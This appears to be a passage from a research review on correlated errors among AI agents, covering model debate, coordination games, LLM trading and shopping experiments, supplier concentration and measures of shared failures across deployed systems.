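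Debate did worst when one central agent combined the others' answers in each round. On the arithmetic test, the small Qwen model's accuracy fell to 43 per cent after two rounds, about half that of a single agent. Becker and colleagues' human crowds also did worse in centralized networks.

In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks. None consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies, even when the debate methods used more computing power.

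### Why debate can fail to help

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent's belief is like an urn of balls, with a different color for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching color for every answer it reads. Suppose five agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60 per cent of the time. On average, the first round adds three right balls and two wrong ones to every urn, so the expected share of right balls stays at 60 per cent.

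Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value, if the agents whose answers it reads hold the same belief on average. Under that condition, debate doesn't make individual agents more accurate on average, but it makes their errors more alike because they all update on the same answers. If five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority vote on their first answers would be right 68 per cent of the time. If they debated until they all agreed and each was still right 60 per cent of the time, the group would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

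The urn model ignores the quality of arguments, so a sound proof and an unsupported guess each add one ball. If agents give more weight to better arguments, debate can raise accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the urn model with a 2025 theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions.

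Choi and colleagues tested the most favorable case by having every agent that found the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy after five rounds rose to 83 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the vote. The experimenters had to know the right answers to do this, so the result only shows what debate could achieve. They also tried rules that don't require knowing the answers, such as having agents keep any answer that matches the majority. These improved on ordinary debate but averaged about 76 per cent at best, slightly below the vote.

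Debate can also make a shared mistake harder to correct. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, model an agent that treats each answer it reads as new evidence. Suppose the agent's own reading favors one answer by 20 to 1, and each message supporting the other answer counts as 2 to 1 evidence for that answer. Four messages combine to 16 to 1, which isn't enough to change the agent's answer. Five combine to 32 to 1, so it switches, even if the messages come from five copies that made the same mistake.

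Estornell and Liu prove that enough similar responses outweigh both the other responses and the question, and that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. When they gave models eleven earlier responses, the models were more likely to repeat an answer if more of the responses contained it. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that once agents' tendency to conform passes a certain level, the group settles into a collective bias.

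In Estornell and Liu's experiments, debate among six copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy from 53 to 88 per cent in arithmetic, but only from 61 to 63 per cent on TruthfulQA. They compared debate with a single answer, so voting alone might explain much of the gain in arithmetic. Accuracy on TruthfulQA reached 69 per cent when they removed redundant and less relevant responses between rounds and had a model correct misconceptions in the rest.

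### What agents do after reading one another

Debate lets agents see one another's answers, but it also gives them more time to work on a question. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by comparing debate with reflection, in which agents reconsider a question for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. Each group had three copies of a small Qwen, Llama or Gemma model.

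After three rounds of debate, the majority answer was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the first vote for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points more accurate for Llama, a gain too small to be conclusive. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, it chose the original majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time.

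Batra and colleagues also ran twelve-round debates. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three debating agents ended up worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. After reflection, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

Many agents changed their minds before they had reasoned through the question again. Batra and colleagues reran cases in which an agent had changed its answer, this time forcing an answer as soon as the agent had read the others' messages. In 49 to 65 per cent of these cases, the agent already gave the new answer, compared with 13 to 35 per cent in the reflection condition. The reasoning an agent writes after reading the others' messages may therefore often justify a choice it has already made. The agents did take account of each other's reasoning as well as their answers, and for Qwen the reasoning in another agent's message had about twice as much influence as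 the answer alone.

That influence is useful when a minority knows something the majority doesn't. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that debate was better than voting only when most of the agents had false information. When one agent had false information, debate was no better, because the other agents outvoted it in a vote. On one test, a single correctly informed agent produced 48 to 81 per cent of the gain that three informed agents did.

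These misinformed agents were free to change their minds, whereas Begin and colleagues had some agents argue for the wrong answer on purpose. With one such agent among ten, debate was right 74.0 per cent of the time and the market 67.6 per cent. With nine, debate's accuracy fell to 44.0 per cent and the market's to 59.6 per cent. So an informed minority can correct a majority that is honestly mistaken, but it had much less success against a majority instructed to mislead.

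### When agreement looks like confirmation

Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models fail together on the same input. *Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer from Gradient Institute, which also published their work, acknowledges that the idea was largely theoretical in mid-2025. The experiments with markets and debates now provide evidence of the mechanism, but only under test conditions and mostly with small models.

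An operator should be less reassured by a unanimous answer the more correlated the agents' errors are. If three independent agents are each right 70 per cent of the time on two-choice questions, a unanimous answer is right 93 per cent of the time. If they always err together, it is right only 70 per cent of the time.

Gradient Institute recommends watching for unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar questions and using different methods to check the agents' work, including human review and fixed rules. For agents that debate, an operator could also record their first answers, because a consensus is better evidence when three agents separately gave the same answer before debating than when they started out split two to one.

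### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Different models share fewer errors than copies of one model do, so a mixed group might give better answers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) tested a method in which several models each write a response and another model combines the responses into a final one. Using different models consistently gave better results than using one model repeatedly.

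Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, got the opposite result when they repeated the strongest model. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a grader based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from GPT-4. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for response length. WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, scored 53.1 on its own, and the others scored between 25.4 and 43.9. The score was 59.1 when they combined one response from each model and 65.7 when they combined six responses from WizardLM. Li and colleagues suspect that the 2024 experiment repeated a weaker model.

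They also tested 13 mixtures of three specialized models on general knowledge, code and mathematics. On each test, six responses from that subject's specialist beat every mixture, though by only 0.1 points on general knowledge. Across more than 70 combinations of models and temperatures, an increase of one standard deviation in the models' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for the same increase in diversity.

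The formula for averages shows how much weaker a second model can be before it does harm. Suppose half of a very large group runs on each of two models, and the weaker model's typical error is r times the better one's. With Begin and colleagues' correlations, mixing beats using only copies of the better model if

[0.68(1 + r²) + 2 × 0.40 × r]/4 < 0.68

This holds if r is below about 1.24, so the weaker model's typical error can be up to about 24 per cent larger than the stronger model's. If the correlation between the two models were 0.60 instead of 0.40, it could be only 6 per cent larger. These limits are only a rough guide for votes or for a model that combines written responses.

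Other results show the same trade-off. Estornell and Liu found that six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88 per cent on arithmetic after debating, but replacing three of them with the much weaker Llama-3 reduced the score to 76 per cent. In the 2026 test on Colombian law, the best model alone beat a vote of fifteen.

Mixing models has improved results when they were about equally accurate, though not always. Li and colleagues combined 30 responses from one model on the general knowledge test, then added a second model. The score rose by about 2 points when the second model was similarly accurate, and fell by more than 1.5 points when it was 5 points less accurate. But when they combined only six responses, three from each of the two similarly accurate models, the mixture scored 70.7 per cent, while six from the better model scored 71.3.

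Mixing models can also help when the questions vary and nobody knows in advance which model suits each one. When Li and colleagues combined their three tests into one, the best mixture scored 60.0 per cent and repeated use of the best all-round model scored 59.7 per cent. Sending each question to the right specialist scored 62.7 per cent, but that required knowing which test the question came from.

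## Experiments with agents that act separately in games and markets

Many AI agents never pool their answers. A navigation agent, for example, picks a road for its own driver. Such agents can do badly by agreeing, even if each choice is sensible, because the road that would be fastest for one car is slow when everyone takes it.

### Two agents and two roads

Suppose two companies each send a van to the same town every morning. Two roads lead there, and each company's agent picks one without knowing the other's choice. The drive takes 20 minutes if the vans take different roads and 40 minutes if they take the same one. If the agents are copies of one model and always give the same answer to the same request, both vans take 40 minutes every day. Both would take 20 if one agent always took the north road and the other the south road.

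Copies can do better than 40 minutes by choosing at random. If each takes the north road with probability p, they take different roads with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half, and the average drive then takes 30 minutes. Two agents with the same p therefore lose, on average, at least 10 minutes a day compared with agents that have separate roles.

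Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove in *The Symmetry Trap* that learning doesn't necessarily remove this loss. They study agents that start out identical and learn by gradient methods, which repeatedly make small adjustments toward higher rewards. In symmetric games that reward players for choosing differently, these agents all settle on the same mixed strategy, meaning the same set of probabilities for their choices.

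In the road example, let p and q be the two agents' probabilities of taking the north road. For the first agent, the north road is faster by 20(1 − 2q) minutes on average, so the agent raises p if q is below one half and lowers it if q is above. The second agent adjusts q in response to p in the same way. If both start at 0.9, the north road is crowded and both lower their probabilities by the same amount. The probabilities stay equal until they reach one half, where neither road is faster on average and the learning stops.

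If the agents start at 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the north road is slightly faster for the first and the south road is slightly faster for the second. Each becomes more likely to take its faster road, until each has a road to itself. Mathematicians call the point where both probabilities are one half a saddle point, because agents that are exactly alike move toward it and agents that differ move away from it. In this example, any difference is enough to separate the agents. Karuturi and colleagues also derive a threshold below which differences in the agents' design do not separate them.

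The trap depends on the agents making identical adjustments. Two vans that learned only from their own trips would probably escape it, because once they happened to take different roads, one would learn to favor north and the other south. Copies of a language model usually can't learn different preferences this way, since they run on the same fixed weights. Karuturi and colleagues report that experiments with language models and other learning agents support their theory, but the work is at an early stage. They presented it at the 2026 ICML workshop *New Frontiers in Game-Theoretic Learning*, whose *call for papers* invited short papers with preliminary results.

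Choosing at random is much less of a disadvantage in a large group. If a hundred vans choose between the two roads by coin toss, each shares its road with 49.5 others on average, compared with 49 under a perfect split. If the vans were instead directed by a hundred copies that all give the same answer, they would all take the same road. In large populations, then, whether agents can vary their choices at all matters more than whether they have separate roles.

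### Matching, differing and simply choosing

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in 16 language models and 301 people in the United States. The researchers used 12 requests, such as to name a city, a color or a month. Participants could give any valid answer in one condition, had to try to match an unseen partner's answer in another, and had to try to give a different answer from their partner's in a third. Each person took part in one condition and could earn a $1 bonus. Each model answered every request 50 times in each condition, without payment.

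The agreement rate is the chance that two randomly drawn answers are the same. If a model names Tokyo 80 per cent of the time and Paris 20 per cent, its agreement rate with a copy of itself is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent.

| | Any valid answer | Matching pays | Differing pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

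Copies of a model agreed far more often than people did, even when the copies had no reason to agree. Ballestero and colleagues call this baseline similarity "primary algorithmic monoculture", and they call it "strategic algorithmic monoculture" when agents adjust their similarity because they are rewarded for matching or differing. For example, the models chose the number 1 in 5.8 per cent of answers when any number would do, but in 78.8 per cent when they had to match. They also switched to "e", the most common letter in English, when they had to match, although it was only their fifth most popular choice when any letter would do.

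The prompts in the matching and differing conditions also included an instruction to think thoroughly, which the first condition's prompt lacked. Some of the change from the first column to the other two may therefore come from the extra thinking. Apart from the incentive, the matching and differing prompts were the same, so the gap between 72 and 27 per cent is better evidence that the models respond to incentives.

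Results varied widely between models. Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, agreed with its copy 92 or 93 per cent of the time, whatever the incentive. DeepSeek-R1's agreement rate fell from 65 per cent when any answer would do to 11 per cent when differing was rewarded. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, agreed slightly less often when matching was rewarded than when any answer would do. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were better at differing than the others, so newer models may have narrowed the gap with people.

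Copies of a model can match easily because the same reasoning leads them to the same answer, but this also makes it hard for them to differ. When they were rewarded for differing, the models mostly proposed in their written reasoning to choose something obscure. This is sensible, but two copies that look for an obscure city in the same way can choose the same one.

A player who can randomize can differ from the partner without predicting the partner's answer. Ballestero and colleagues prove that choosing uniformly among n options gives a different answer with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the partner does. With the 26 letters of the alphabet, that is 96 per cent. The people agreed 3.5 per cent of the time, about the rate for random choice among 29 options, so they may have succeeded just because their answers varied. Random choice is much worse for matching, where it succeeds with probability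 1/n.

The shortfall adds up quickly in larger groups, since even ten agents form 45 pairs. When the aim is to differ, ten copies of a typical model in this experiment would have about 12 pairs that make the same choice, on average. Ten different models would have about four such pairs, and ten people would have fewer than two.

### Ways to make copies differ

Ballestero and colleagues retested ten of the models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. The lowest temperature raised agreement in all three conditions, while the highest lowered it, but not by a statistically significant amount. People still did better than the models when differing was rewarded. Even if a higher temperature did reduce agreement, the added randomness would make it harder for agents to match when they need to.

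They also gave 14 models personas based on 50 of the human participants, telling the models that they were playing for someone with a particular age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. The models' agreement rates moved toward the human ones, but when players were rewarded for differing, copies of the same model still gave the same answer much more often than people did. Personas didn't help pairs of different models to differ, and made them worse at matching.

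Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect on average, though it helped models that don't reason in writing to give different answers. Changing the procedure worked better. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time and different models 4 per cent. The models can therefore produce enough valid answers to avoid matching, but they seldom randomize well unless someone sets the task up that way. A company could go further by having ordinary software make the random draw, or by assigning each agent a road.

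*The Clone Game* describes a learning rule that gives agents a bonus for actions that few others take. Across six simple games, the rule reduced a measure of how often agents choose the same action from 0.569 to 0.430, compared with a standard rule, while keeping 94 per cent of the standard rule's payoff. Agents win a matching game by choosing the same action, but doing so also lets an attacker who finds a trick that works against that action use it on all of them. The average success rate of such attacks fell from 61 to 47 per cent.

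### Do more capable models trade alike?

The effect of acting alike is less clear-cut in trading than in the road game. Investors who all buy an underpriced share push its price up to its true value, but they can also all be wrong about that value. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies both possibilities and argues that more capable models could make a market riskier because they behave more alike.

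Ross and colleagues first gave seven models 64 invented trading situations, which varied the gap between a share's price and its estimated value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They averaged each model's response over five attempts and subtracted the part predicted by the gap. For example, a model that usually buys one share for every dollar by which the price is below the estimated value would be expected to buy 20 shares when the gap is $20. If it buys 26, the remainder is 6. They then calculated how closely the remainders of each pair of models rose and fell together.

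The remainders of two models were more strongly correlated when the models' average capability was higher, whether measured by MMLU-Pro scores or by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. One model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.5, so averaging even an unlimited number of models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

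The trend with capability is less certain than its statistics suggest. The regression treated the 21 pairs formed by seven models as independent observations, although each model appears in six pairs. If one weak model trades oddly, all six of its pairs will have low correlations, and the analysis will count that model's behaviour six times. The paper also lists eight models instead of seven. Two of the eight scored about 35 per cent on MMLU-Pro while the rest scored between 72 and 88, so the trend on that measure could depend heavily on one or two models. Repeating the analysis with each model left out in turn would show how much the trend depends on any one of them.

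Random variation could also produce the trend. The stronger models might look more alike just because their answers vary less from one attempt to the next. If a weaker model's answers vary more, averaging five attempts leaves more noise in its remainders, which lowers the measured correlation. Two models whose underlying tendencies correlate at 0.8 would appear to correlate at only 0.4 if noise made up half the variance of each model's remainders.

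A remainder includes everything in a model's trading other than its response to the gap, such as buying more when analysts are optimistic, so it isn't necessarily a mistake either. Two good traders should respond similarly to useful information, and this similarity would count as correlation in the analysis.

Ross and colleagues found no significant effect from two models sharing a company, and conclude that using more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behavior. This conclusion is too strong. If the seven models all come from the list of eight, only three of the 21 pairs share a company, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. In Ballestero and colleagues' much larger test, replacing a copy of a model with a different model cut clashes by two-thirds when agents were rewarded for acting differently.

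### A market that follows the news

Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market for a single stock. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders were programs that bought and sold at random. The rest were agents running on one language model. Each agent was given the price, its own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The price rose when traders bought more than they sold and fell when they sold more.

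The more agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When agents made up the whole market, the average gap between the two was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini agents did best because they traded most aggressively, ordering about 1.5 shares for every dollar of mispricing, compared with 1.15 for Sonnet. Agreement helped here because orders in the same direction corrected the price faster. However, the agents could see roughly what the share was worth, which gave them a large advantage over the random traders.

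In the next experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of commentary each round. When the commentary was general and mixed in tone, the agents still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. When all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the average gap between the price and the true value grew as agents replaced random traders. With only agents in the market, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

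After the first jump in value, the true value is $120 and the price is still near $100, so agents should buy. An agent that believes the false commentary instead lowers its estimate to between $84 and $96, depending on how it applies the correction, and sells. Every order moved the price toward the true value when the commentary was mixed, but only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's did so when it was false.

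However, the commentary both misinformed the agents and instructed them to trade on the lower estimate, so the result may partly measure how well they follow instructions. Human traders given the same unanimous advice in every round might have sold too, but the experiment had no human group for comparison. Ross and colleagues ran each setting only three times, compared with five for the market without commentary. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

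Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction least often, but three models are too few to establish that capability made things worse. All the agents in each market ran on the same model and read the same commentary, so the results can't show whether mixing models would have helped. Mixing them probably wouldn't have helped much if every model had believed the false claim. Varying what the agents read might help more. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* isolates this factor by changing how many documents trading agents have in common, while giving them identical market data and no way to communicate.

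### When agreement helps and when it harms

Agreement by itself doesn't change how well agents do on average. Suppose a hundred people each have an agent choose between two restaurants. A meal is worth 10 at the better one and 6 at the other, and each agent picks the better one 80 per cent of the time. If both restaurants have plenty of room, the average meal is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, whether the agents choose independently or all follow one recommendation. With one recommendation, though, everyone gets the better meal or everyone gets the worse one.

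The result changes when people's choices affect one another. If each restaurant has 60 seats and anyone turned away gets nothing, a shared recommendation leaves 40 people without a meal, and the average value falls to about 5.5. If the agents choose independently, about 80 people go to the better restaurant and 20 to the other, so about 20 miss out and the average is about 7.2. Two friends who want to eat together do better with a shared recommendation, because it always sends them to the same place, while independent choices do so only 68 per cent of the time.

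Agreement among separate agents therefore helps when the agents need to make the same choice and harms when they compete for limited space or positions, as on roads or for the jobs in the hiring models. When their combined actions change something that affects everyone, such as a price, agreement helps if the signal they share is right. If the signal is wrong, agreement does harm because the agents all make the same mistake and their errors don't cancel out.

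The same agents can face more than one of these conditions. Investors' agents that correctly judge a share to be overpriced make its price more accurate by selling, but if they all try to sell before the buyers run out, some of their clients will do badly.

### What shopping agents buy

Shoppers mostly don't affect one another, but sellers depend heavily on shoppers' combined choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had AI agents choose one of eight products in each of eight categories, such as fitness watches, toilet paper and mousepads. They ran each category 1,000 times for each model and shuffled the products' positions on the page every time.

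The agents concentrated their choices on a few products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 per cent of the time. The agents never bought some brands. This concentration isn't necessarily a mistake, because a popular product may be the best value. Human shoppers also have favorites, but Allouah and colleagues didn't compare the agents with people.

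Other tests had a right answer. When one of the eight otherwise identical products cost 10 per cent less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it 32.5 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 always chose it. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, GPT-4o failed to choose it 72 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 15 per cent of the time. Newer models generally made fewer of these mistakes.

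The agents' choices also depended on where a product appeared on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 per cent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when the same product was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove the bias, and neither did replacing the page with a plain text list. In the list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favored the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third.

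Allouah and colleagues measured these preferences by randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels and fitting a statistical model to the agents' choices. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop multiplied the odds that the agent picked a product by about 6.7, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 43 per cent. The same label would raise a 10 per cent chance to 24 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20 per cent with GPT-4.1. All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, but by different amounts.

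A seller's sales can therefore change when its customers' agents switch models. If every shopper used Claude Sonnet 4 and then switched to GPT-4.1, the Fitbit's share of sales would fall from 45 to about 25 per cent, even if the watch and its price stayed the same. If shoppers were divided equally among the three models and only the Claude users switched, its share would fall by about 7 points instead of 20.

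A model update can also cause the change, without any shopper requesting it. Between the preview and release versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the products' market shares shifted sharply, and the model's preference for one row of the page over the other reversed. Models that keep the same name usually change less. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their August 2025 tests in late September, they found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the top row more strongly than before.

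Sellers can also learn what wording makes a particular model more likely to choose their product. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the description of one randomly chosen product in each category, using only its real features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but a few had large effects. A new title for a desk pad raised its share by 21.8 percentage points among GPT-4.1 shoppers, 5.3 points among Claude Sonnet 4 shoppers and a statistically insignificant 2 points among Gemini 2.5 Flash shoppers. A seller who finds such a title gains from every copy of the model it works on, but gains less if shoppers' agents run on several models.

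## Deployed systems and recorded failures

Most prominent AI agents run on models from three companies.

### Who supplies the models

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 general-purpose agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025 and either attracted wide interest or came from a large or prominent developer. Five of them come from companies incorporated in China, and Chinese developers run their own models. Nearly all the others relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from the Chinese developers and these three American companies, agent builders mostly use a model that someone else trained.

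The index counts each product once, regardless of how many users it has. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among model providers, which could spread the agents across many models or leave most of them on the most popular one. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, supports only OpenAI's models. Outsiders would have trouble measuring the mix of models in use, because only seven of the 30 agents have published, stable details that let a website recognize their traffic.

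British financial regulators, who survey firms about AI every two years, have more detailed figures. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to which 118 firms responded. The survey asked firms to name their top three outside suppliers of models, and three companies received 44 per cent of the mentions. That isn't their share of the models in use, because the survey didn't weight suppliers by how many models they provide. If every firm had named three suppliers, each would have named 1.3 of the leading three on average.

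Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives newer figures from 196 firms.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems or uses supplied by third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Top three model suppliers, share of those reported | 18% | 44% | 54% |

The table shows only a rough trend because the wording of the categories and the number of firms that answered changed between surveys. In 2026, for example, the last row covers suppliers of model APIs, which a firm's software uses to send requests to a hosted model.

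The kind of AI that firms use has changed even more. In 2024, base models accounted for 17 per cent of uses. The most common models used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. A firm can train these models on its own records. By 2026, generative AI made up 56 per cent of reported systems. The two surveys counted different things, but many more of the systems firms use can now inherit a supplier's errors.

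Financial firms elsewhere also depend on a few suppliers. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 76 per cent of industry respondents relied on OpenAI. Two respondents picked at random would both rely on it about 58 per cent of the time (0.76²), but they might use different OpenAI models or use them for different jobs.

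### What more suppliers would change

Staufer and colleagues warn that dependence on a few base models may create single points of failure, through outages, price changes or updates that make a model less safe. They also see an advantage, since evaluators can concentrate on those few models.

Extra suppliers protect against outages much better than against shared errors. If two suppliers are each down 0.1 per cent of the time and their outages are unrelated, a firm that can switch instantly between them is without a model only 0.0001 per cent of the time. But with the error correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to at most 2.5 independent judges.

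Even the protection against outages depends on being able to switch suppliers. According to Lewis Silkin, firms in the 2026 survey described many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

Firms may also be unable to tell which errors they would share with a rival. In the 2024 survey, 46 per cent of firms that used or planned to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the technology, largely because other companies had built the models.

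### Measuring who fails everywhere

A supplier's market share doesn't reveal how often the systems built on its models fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this outcome homogenization:

H = share of people whom every system fails/product of the systems' failure rates

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly refuse the same 0.1 per cent. If all three wrongly refuse the same 0.5 per cent, H is 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5. An H of 1 means that joint failures are as common as they would be if errors were independent, and 0 means that no applicant is wrongly refused by all three.

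Dividing by the expected rate is meant to separate homogenization from accuracy, and in Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, H had little or no correlation with accuracy. But the two can't be separated completely. For two systems with the same failure rate p and error correlation ρ,

H = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

At a correlation of 0.3, H is 2.2 if each system fails 20 per cent of people and 30.7 if each fails 1 per cent. The systems with the higher H jointly fail fewer people, 0.3 per cent compared with 8.8 per cent. A regulator who wants to know how many people are failed by every system therefore needs the joint failure rate as well as H.

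Bommasani and colleagues used H to test the component-sharing hypothesis, the idea that shared data or models lead to shared failures. Their results were mixed.

To test the effect of sharing training data, the researchers trained separate models to predict different facts about the same people. From a US census survey, for example, the models predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a different random sample from the same source.

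Sharing records generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong. Error rates stayed almost the same, so checking only accuracy would have missed the difference. In some cases, separate records led to as much homogenization or more, and the two arrangements gave similar results when the data sets were large.

Homogenization was also greater for individuals than for racial groups. In the census data, the group figures stayed near 1, so an audit by race would have found little wrong even though more individuals received wrong predictions from every model than chance predicts. However, every wrong prediction counted as a failure, including mistakes that could benefit the person, such as overestimating their income.

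The results for shared models were less clear. In one experiment, Bommasani and colleagues tested how well models detected earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models were trained from scratch, and others were built on CLIP, a base model for images. The models trained from scratch had the most homogeneous failures, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these models learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so.

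Failures were also more homogeneous when developers left CLIP's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output than when they adjusted all the weights. The researchers found the same with RoBERTa, a base model for text, although there they could compare only groups, because each task used different texts. A third method changed less than 0.1 per cent of RoBERTa's weights but led to about as much homogenization as changing all of them, so the number of weights that models share is a poor predictor of how homogeneous their failures are.

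The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis much more strongly for shared data than for shared models. The experiments suggest that agents built only by prompting a model, without changing its weights, may share more failures than agents whose models are trained further. This is weak evidence about today's agents, because the experiments tested small models on simple classification tasks in 2022.

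### Commercial systems on the same cases

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial products from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. They used records from 2020 to 2022 of how these products performed on 11 standard data sets, with about 1.7 million data points according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). The tasks were reading facial expressions, recognizing spoken commands and judging whether a text was positive or negative, and three rival systems attempted each one.

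The table gives five of the data sets. Its last column multiplies the three systems' error rates, as H does.

| Data set | Best system wrong | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facial expressions (FER+) | 15.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.004% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
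| Takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

On each of the 11 data sets, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On many of them, the other two systems were both wrong on about half of the cases that the best system got wrong. So if the best system misrecognized a customer's spoken command, the chance that both of the others would too was about even.

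Toups and colleagues used independence as the baseline without adjusting it for difficulty, because a case that is hard for one kind of model or person may be easy for another. They examined difficulty separately. Ten people had labeled each facial expression, and the systems failed together more often on faces that the people disagreed about. But the systems also failed together on some faces that all ten labeled the same way.

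They also calculated how much difficulty would have to vary between cases to explain the results if the systems were otherwise independent. On average, about a quarter of the cases would need an error rate some 3.5 times the overall rate. For example, three systems that each err 15 per cent of the time overall would err 52.5 per cent of the time on the hard quarter and 2.5 per cent on the rest. All three would then be wrong on 3.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent if every case were equally hard.

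Toups and colleagues consider such a gap quite extreme, but it doesn't seem implausible for a collection that mixes clear recordings with noisy ones. Jo's later work on language models found that difficulty can explain much of the apparent similarity between models. Whatever the cause, a person whom all three systems misunderstand has no better product to switch to.

Improving one system did little for people whom its rivals also failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system gained a net 303 correct answers on a set of 12,000 takeaway reviews. It corrected its answers on 78 reviews that all three systems had got wrong, but it also made new mistakes on 78 that both its rivals got wrong, so the number of joint failures didn't fall. Across all the improvements in the data, cases that both rivals had got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors a system could have corrected but only about 10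 per cent of those it did correct.

This pattern would appear even if the companies shared nothing. Cases that both rivals already get right tend to be easy, so a system that improves will usually correct those first. The pattern still means that error rates can fall with little progress for the people who are worst served.

Toups and colleagues also compared the judgments of two models and two dermatologists on whether skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant. The dermatologists' results were even more homogeneous than the models'. On the photographs that both dermatologists judged correctly, both models failed about as often as they would if their errors were independent, which suggests that much of the overlap in the models' errors arose because some photographs were harder to judge.

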